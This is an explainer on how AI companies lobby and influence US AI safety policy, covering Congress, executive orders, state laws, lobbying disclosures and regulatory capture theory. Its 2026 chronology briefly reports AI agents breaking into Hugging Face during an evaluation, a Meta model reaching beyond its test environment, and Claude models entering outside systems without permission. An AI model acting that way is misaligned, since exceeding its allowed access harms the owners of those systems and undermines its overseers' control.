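# The Political Influence of AI Companies on AI Safety Policy in the United States

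## Who makes AI safety policy, and which companies have a stake in it

AI safety policy is the set of laws, orders, standards and agreements meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harm includes deliberate misuse (such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), accidents, and the loss of human control over an AI system. No single law or agency governs AI safety in the United States. Congress, the president, federal agencies, state governments and AI companies each set part of the policy, and the companies try to influence what all the others do.

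Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Developers can connect these models to software tools to make agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Lawmakers tend to treat frontier models separately because dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first, and because few companies can afford to train them.

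AI companies have a large financial stake in AI safety policy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Spending on AI lobbying (paid, direct contact with officials to affect policy) reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record for lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026.

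### Congress

Congress has the strongest powers. It can pass a statute that binds every developer in the country, set penalties, fund an agency to enforce it, and override conflicting state laws (preemption). It has not yet passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, in practice 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

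Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) puts them at 54 Senate seats or more and, based on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. With 54 senators, they would need six Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need thirteen Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House.

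Observers disagree about how soon Congress could enact federal AI regulation. In September, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement very unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won Congress, because any serious bill would have to survive President Trump's veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected a strong bill within the first months of 2027. Hashim reasoned that Democrats now need fewer Republican votes, that Republicans have less reason to fear crossing Trump, and that companies preparing for a possible Democratic president will soften their opposition. The forecast depends on Trump signing the bill, which Hashim concedes is uncertain.

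Some of Congress's powers do not require the president's signature. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas and open investigations, and a Senate majority can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists both investigations and nominations among the ways Democrats can now challenge the administration.

### The president and executive orders

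An executive order is a written directive by which a president sets policy, usually for the executive branch. It can have the force of law only if it rests on a power granted to the president by Article II of the Constitution or delegated by Congress in a statute (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021).

Whether safety rules are mandatory or voluntary matters a good deal to AI companies. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. On 2 June 2026, President Trump instead asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials gained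 no authority to approve or block a release, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

Executive orders have other limits. A president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not appropriated or to repeal a state law, and courts can set aside an order that exceeds the president's powers. When Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. On 29 September 2026, he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He could change the term federal agencies use by himself, but he had to ask Congress to write the new term into law.

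Executive orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a rule that federal contractors must tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Biden's AI order lasted about fifteen months before Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. A favourable order therefore helps a company only temporarily, which is one reason companies on every side of the argument also lobby Congress.

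### Agencies and states

Federal agencies act within the powers Congress has given them. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers but cannot license or forbid the models. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The Pentagon has influence as a customer. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* recounts.

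States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, and without a federal statute, they have written most of the binding rules. California matters most because several frontier developers are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower transparency law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. A company may find it cheaper to apply one large state's rules everywhere than to run its models differently in each state, so a California law can have national effects. Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more state activity after Democratic victories in several governors' races.

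### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to follow a practice that no law requires. Seven companies made the first prominent set in July 2023, when they promised the Biden White House, among other things, to have their models tested before release. The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026.

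The accord has four layers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

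The accord's terms resemble what a safety statute might require, but they created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, told reporters that it was only a start, while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

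### What regulation would cost or earn each kind of company

For a frontier developer, a safety law means testing, paperwork, outside audits and possibly a later release, in a market where a lead of a few months is valuable. The same law can also benefit a large developer, which can afford fixed compliance costs that would burden a smaller rival. A rule that binds everyone also removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful alone. Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for binding rules. It endorsed SB 53, and in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

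OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 its leaders had joined those of Anthropic, Google and xAI in calling for a slower AI race, as Basu reports. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the donors and organisations in AI politics. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers want one federal law to replace state rules.

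Some venture capitalists allied with Trump see AI developers' safety warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to get rules that favor them. Sacks has argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic think the race is too fast, they can slow themselves down. The counterargument is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Both sincere and cynical developers would therefore ask for rules that bind their competitors, so the request alone does not reveal a developer's motives.

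AI policy affects large platforms and cloud providers in more ways. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta put AI into products that many people already use, so rules on liability or on children's use of chatbots affect them directly. Those that rent out computing power also lose business if AI development slows. Google and Meta are frontier developers too, and a single company can have conflicting interests. Meta opposed SB 1047. It had released models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot easily shut down a copy that somebody else is running. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, by contrast, proposed government licences in 2023 for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. A large cloud provider would have been well placed to obtain such a licence.

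Limits on data centres may worry these companies more than safety testing does. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning, issued the day after the midterms, that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Such limits mostly concern land, water and electricity, so they fall outside AI safety policy as defined here, but the companies divide their political attention between the two.

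Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell to nearly all the developers and earn more as those customers train and run more models. Testing requirements cost them little directly, but export controls reduce their sales, above all in China, and any rule that slowed data centre construction would do the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. He was more accommodating about voluntary measures, saying at the signing of the September 2026 accord that "safety is how trust is earned".

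The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) holds stakes in many young companies, few of which have compliance departments. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argue that regulation entrenches the largest firms and helps China, and that a single federal law should replace the states' rules. The entrenchment argument has some merit where compliance costs are fixed, but less where a law applies only to developers of the largest models, which most start-ups will never train. According to Gage, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future.

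Trade associations lobby on behalf of many members, so a company can oppose a bill through one without publicly leading the opposition. TechNet, whose members include large technology companies and start-ups, opposed SB 1047. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, supported the 2025 proposal for a fixed-term moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

### Safety groups, unions and consumer advocates

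The organisations that campaign for stricter rules are also divided, and some of their money comes from the industry. Safety nonprofits such as Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 1047, concentrate on catastrophic risk. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna established Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), a major philanthropic donor in this area. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, is one of the largest donors to the campaign for regulating frontier developers. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates of both parties who favour safety rules. Gage also lists Chris Larsen, co-founder of the payments company Ripple, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street among the funders of allied groups.

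Two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, help fund the Guardrails Alliance, whose supporters believe the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. The alliance wants to make the industry's political money "toxic", which is in tension with Anthropic's donation to the safety network.

Consumer and child-safety groups mostly work on harms that people already experience, such as fraud or chatbots that endanger children. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have suspended state protections. In January 2026, however, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on children's use of AI.

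These groups found common ground in June 2026, when a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the reaction, including that of labour unions and consumer advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected separately, saying the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

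### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- **October 2023:** Biden signed an executive order with reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office.
- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
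- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **Spring 2026:** Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its ability to find security flaws in software.
- **May 2026:** The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
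- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed the order that asks companies for government access to frontier models before release.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their draft federal AI law.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **August and September 2026:** Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment, and Anthropic's count of cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission rose to four.
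- **29 September 2026:** Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate, which they will take up in January 2027.

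## Influence, lobbying and regulatory capture: what the terms mean

Lobbying records show how hard AI companies try to shape policy, but not whether they succeed. Influence is the difference between the policy a government adopted and the policy it would have adopted without a given actor's efforts. Nobody can observe that alternative policy, so anyone who claims that a company influenced a law has to estimate it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that influence, unlike lobbying, cannot be observed.

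Spending is the easiest evidence of influence to find, but it is also easy to misread. A company may spend most on the issues where it is losing, and two companies that lobby on opposite sides may cancel each other out. Access is slightly better evidence, since an official who meets an executive at least hears the argument, but the official may then ignore it. A vote that matches a company's position can also mislead. Suppose a senator votes against a testing bill after ten meetings with a developer that opposes it. If the senator had campaigned on a promise to oppose all new technology regulation, the meetings probably changed nothing. The developer could still have influenced the result in other ways, such as helping the senator win the election or supplying arguments that persuaded colleagues.

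People can also agree on all the facts and disagree about whether an industry won, because they compare the outcome with different baselines. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a rule, so that compliance costs billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the original proposal but worse off than with no rule.

Influence can also improve a policy, so the word does not carry the accusation that "capture" does. Developers often know more about their models than officials do, and can influence a bill by correcting a technical error in it.

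### Regulatory capture

Much of the modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Readers now closely associate the article with regulatory capture, though the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

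Stigler argued that an industry may want to use the government's power to compel in order to obtain a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products or fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often worth more than cash. Stigler's example was a quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Such schemes survive because each consumer loses too little to study them, while the refiners have a great deal at stake.

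To test the theory, Stigler compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where long average rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. The pattern is consistent with railroad pressure, but the calculation included no measure of anything the railroads did. In an anniversary essay for ProMarket, the Stigler Center's publication, Coglianese lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

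*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) proposed a stricter definition, under which capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers both the laws that legislatures pass and the way agencies apply them. An industry can benefit from a rule without capture under this definition, because the benefit may be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that also serves the public.

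Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry has reduced the value of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. In *Conclusion*, the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter express this in terms of a regulation's benefits (B), its costs (K) and the value lost through capture (C). If the minimum worthwhile net benefit is zero, capture is weak when B − K − C is above zero and strong when it is below zero.

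Suppose a testing law would bring benefits worth $100 million a year at a cost of $40 million. If industry pressure destroys $20 million of the benefits, the law is weakly captured. The public still gains $40 million a year, and the right response is to repair the law. If the pressure destroys $70 million, the law is strongly captured, and the public loses $10 million a year. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies are weakly captured at worst, and that strong capture is rare.

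Stigler was mainly concerned with companies that acquire rules to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules or their enforcement to save themselves money. They think it has become the more common kind, partly because so much modern regulation protects health, safety and the environment. In one of their examples, which bears on the dispute over state AI laws, federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised.

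They consider deregulation by elected politicians less likely to count as corrosive capture than deregulation by an agency that drifts away from its legal duties, because voters can approve or punish what politicians do. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, so President Trump's decision to repeal it is weak evidence of capture, even though some AI companies and investors welcomed the decision.

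### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could prove the claim wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that and toward the industry's interest;
- deliberate industry action that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

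Many well-known allegations fail on the last point. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

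Historians have also blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, re-examined the record and found no sign of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

A motive and a benefit are therefore not enough to show capture. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) lists other reasons policy may match an industry's wishes, including that the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution in its study of public comments on AI rules.

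The standard is perhaps too demanding for everyday use. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not approve a single new major airline between 1938 and the time Stigler wrote, comes closest to meeting it, but Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of industry action incomplete even there. They accept that their approach will miss some real capture, because they think false alarms are far more common. They also concede that citizens and policymakers will nearly always have to make practical judgments on inconclusive data. For example, a legislator who suspects that a company is weakening a safety agency has to decide what to do before archival evidence is available.

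### Rent-seeking and cultural capture

Rent-seeking is using political effort to gain income that a company could not earn in a competitive market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) uses the term interchangeably with regulatory capture, as many writers do. It is useful to distinguish them because rent-seeking is an activity and capture is a result. A chip maker that lobbies unsuccessfully for a factory subsidy has engaged in rent-seeking without achieving capture.

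In cultural capture, regulators come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public, without bribes, threats or job offers. James Kwak, a legal scholar, developed the idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. According to ProMarket's summary, Kwak thinks this happens because regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

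Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from an honest opinion. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak called this the hard part of writing the paper, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that data on such social ties are hard to find. For example, an official who once worked for an AI developer might now argue that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. The official may have absorbed this view from colleagues or reached it independently, and would give the same speeches in either case. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual standard here too, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies set out to produce it for their own gain.

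### Three invented cases

**A longer reporting deadline.** A state bill would require developers to report serious security incidents within 24 hours. The companies give the legislature records of past incidents showing that engineers usually need about three days to tell a real break-in from a false alarm. The legislature extends the deadline to 72 hours.

The companies had influence, since the deadline would otherwise have stayed at 24 hours. This is not capture, because the state wanted reports it could act on, and the longer deadline produces more of them. If the companies had withheld records showing that 24 hours was enough, it would have been a form of information capture, in which an industry controls a regulator's decisions by dominating the technical information behind them.

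Another bill sets a maximum fine of $50 million for a developer that conceals a dangerous accident. The state's largest developer threatens to move its headquarters elsewhere. A week later the bill's sponsor cuts the maximum to $5 million and gives no other reason.

Suppose that concealing an accident saves a developer about $20 million, and that the state discovers half of all concealed accidents. A $50 million fine then has an expected cost of $25 million, which makes concealment unprofitable, but a $5 million fine has an expected cost of only $2.5 million and leaves concealment profitable. The bill has moved away from the public interest and toward the company's, and the company's threat is the likely cause. The case meets all three parts of the standard and so counts as capture, with two reservations. If the state would have lost more in jobs and taxes than it gained from deterrence,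 the sponsor may have served the public interest. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated pattern, so one successful threat does not prove that the company has captured the state's AI policy as a whole.

A legislator introduces a bill that would require outside safety tests, and several AI companies say they oppose it. The committee chair never schedules a hearing, and the bill dies at the end of the session.

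The case as described does not prove capture. Most bills die in committee, and the chair may have thought this one was badly drafted, disagreed with it or run out of time. It would count as capture if the bill served the public interest and emails showed that the chair had planned a hearing and cancelled it at the companies' request. It would not meet the definition if the chair dropped the bill only because a fight with the industry seemed likely, since the companies would not have acted to stop the hearing. Some people would find this exclusion unsatisfying, because a company feared enough to get its way without asking is very powerful. The case also shows why successful influence can be hard to detect, since a cancelled hearing leaves no amendments or votes to examine.

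### The objection that "capture" means any policy the speaker dislikes

Coglianese observes that people on the left tend to see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right tend to see it in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea".

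AI policy provides examples from both directions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the danger of capture as a reason not to write laws specially for AI, since the largest technology companies would end up shaping them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, see the companies' influence over regulation as a threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles for 27 established patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document companies' tactics, but establishing capture in the stricter sense would also require evidence that the tactics made a policy worse. Ball warns that lawyers, health care providers, schools and media companies might also try to use a central AI regulator to slow down a technology that threatens their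 incomes.

The objection fairly describes how people talk. It has less force against a claim that meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because whoever makes the claim has to say what the public interest required and show what the industry did. Reasonable people will still disagree about the public interest, so in an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as the benchmark and asking whether an industry has pulled an agency away from them. This approach works poorly for frontier AI at the federal level, where agencies have no general safety statute to depart from, but it is more promising in California and New York.

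### What AI policy experts reported

The most direct research on capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked what AI regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted, and which channels of influence mattered most.

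| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding or access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
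| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping what the press reports | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, speaking invitations and similar benefits | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared corrosive capture, meaning weak rules or none. The possibility that companies would use regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it applied to AI at the time. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to define the public interest. Only one goal, preventing harm, came up in nearly every interview.

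The numbers in the table are based on expert opinion, and Wei and colleagues did not measure whether any channel changed a policy. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have affected the answers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and four of the 17 interviews were with people at European or British organisations.

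The study also predates the fight over California's SB 1047 and the large super PACs that AI investors and executives have funded. Donations would probably rank higher if someone repeated the interviews today.

### When business wins

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Corporate managers usually got the rules they preferred, and Culpepper attributes this to a lack of public attention. When voters do not follow an issue, politicians gain little from mastering it, so they defer to the companies that understand it. Once voters start to care, the companies' expertise counts for less, and politicians compete to take the popular side.

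*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, an article from Georgetown Law, similarly treats capture as a natural result of too little public involvement. A mine safety study that Moss and Carpenter describe gives this view some support. It found that public attention and changes of political leadership affected enforcement in ways that industry influence could not explain.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, tracks 98 randomly selected issues on which groups lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002. Policy did not change on roughly six in ten of them over four years, and the side with more money did not reliably win. Defenders of existing policy have the advantage because a proposal must pass several stages and opponents need to stop it at only one. The book argues that money still matters, because existing policy already reflects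 wealthy groups' past victories and those groups can often win simply by preventing change.

The theories agree in some situations and differ in others:

| | Company defends existing policy | Company wants to change policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Little public attention** | Both theories predict success. | Culpepper predicts success, Baumgartner and colleagues a struggle. |
| **Much public attention** | Culpepper predicts trouble, Baumgartner and colleagues an advantage. | Both theories predict trouble. |

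Applied to AI, Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will do best on matters few voters follow, such as the amount of computing power at which a law applies to a model, or the wording of a testing standard. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than their opponents. The theory also predicts that companies will lose ground when an accident or a scandal puts AI in the news.

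Baumgartner and colleagues' findings suggest that companies will be better at blocking AI safety laws than at removing them. The Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws fits both theories, because the moratorium's supporters were trying to change existing policy under heavy public attention. SB 1047 is a better test because it also drew a great deal of attention, yet its opponents won when the governor vetoed it. That result fits the advantage of defending existing policy, though a single veto has many possible causes.

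The advantage of defending existing policy can also shift from one side to another. Until 2025, a company that wanted no binding rules for frontier models could defend the status quo. Now that California and New York have passed their laws, a company that wants Congress to override them needs a new statute, as do supporters of a strong federal safety law. The advantage is much smaller in the White House, because executive orders don't have to pass Congress.

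## Lobbying and the supply of expertise

AI companies use lobbyists to reach the people drafting safety bills and give them reasons to change the wording. Federal law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying but not what they ask for, and much of the technical information they give officials never becomes public.

### Who has to register, and what they report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who represents a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A contact counts only if it is with a covered official, such as a member of Congress, a congressional or White House staff member, or a senior political appointee. Most career civil servants are not covered officials, so an engineer from a frontier developer could discuss testing methods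 every week with a career scientist at CAISI without making a lobbying contact.

A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500. Both then file quarterly reports, such as Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), on a standard form. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, while a company reports its lobbying expenses. Filers also list the bills and issues they worked on, the lobbyists involved, and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

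Organisations that file lobbying disclosures do not have to reveal which side they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic favours strict controls on chip exports and Nvidia opposes them, but both could list the same bill in the same words. Filers also name only the House or the Senate, not the members they met.

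Each lobbying report gives one spending total for all subjects. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Meta lobbied on children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports, among other things. Outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on each, so any estimate of "AI lobbying" depends on how an analyst divides the totals. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put AI lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025 at a record $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier. That figure includes spending by copyright owners, who often oppose the AI companies.

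Other work does not appear in federal lobbying reports. A former official who tells a company whom to call and what to say, but makes no calls, does not have to register. States have their own disclosure rules, so the federal reports omit most of what companies spent fighting or supporting California's bills. Testimony to Congress and written comments on proposed rules do not count as lobbying contacts, though they are usually public.

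### How much the companies spend

| Company | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, with Microsoft's from Raw Story and Anthropic's from Quartz (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Totals can differ between sources. For example, Raw Story puts Alphabet's 2025 spending at $16.6 million, probably because it counts subsidiaries that file separately.

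The large platforms still spend the most on lobbying, but spending by the specialist AI companies is growing faster. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that every two weeks. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025.

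Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

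The $7.5 million may be too high. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company's reported expenses already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income.

Lobbying money mostly pays for people. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 324 lobbyists between them in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. Thirty of the lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, which did not always want the same thing.

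An executive at a safety group told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has asked for binding safety rules and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI.

### A worked example: lobbying as a share of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. POGO's $7.5 million covers three companies, so Anthropic's own lobbying must have cost less than that:

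$7.5 million ÷ $17 billion = 0.044%

A more realistic estimate starts with the $1.97 million that Anthropic reported for the second quarter. If its spending then grew by 23%, like that of the three companies combined, it reached about $2.4 million:

$2.4 million ÷ $17 billion = 0.014%

Anthropic spends 14 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue, and it could spend ten times as much without much strain on its budget.

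The ratio of lobbying spending to revenue does not measure Anthropic's influence, or even its effort to gain influence. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.18 million on lobbying and had revenue of $1.4 billion, a ratio of 0.084%. Over the following year, its lobbying spending roughly doubled, but the ratio fell by more than four-fifths because revenue grew twelvefold. The ratio also excludes other political spending, such as Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, about as much as it would spend on lobbying in four years at the estimated rate.

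### Lobbying as help for allies

Political scientists disagree about what companies get for this money. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, even though these legislators don't need persuading. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that this is because legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on. In this account, a lobbyist gives an ally free labour, such as research, draft text and information about how colleagues plan to vote, so that the ally can do more for a goal they share.

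Suppose a senator's staff have 100 hours and plan to split them evenly between an AI testing bill and a farm bill. A company that supports the testing bill supplies a technical memo and draft amendments that would have taken the staff 40 hours. The office can now put 90 hours' worth of work into the testing bill without taking time from the farm bill. The testing bill has a better chance of passing, even though the senator's opinions have not changed.

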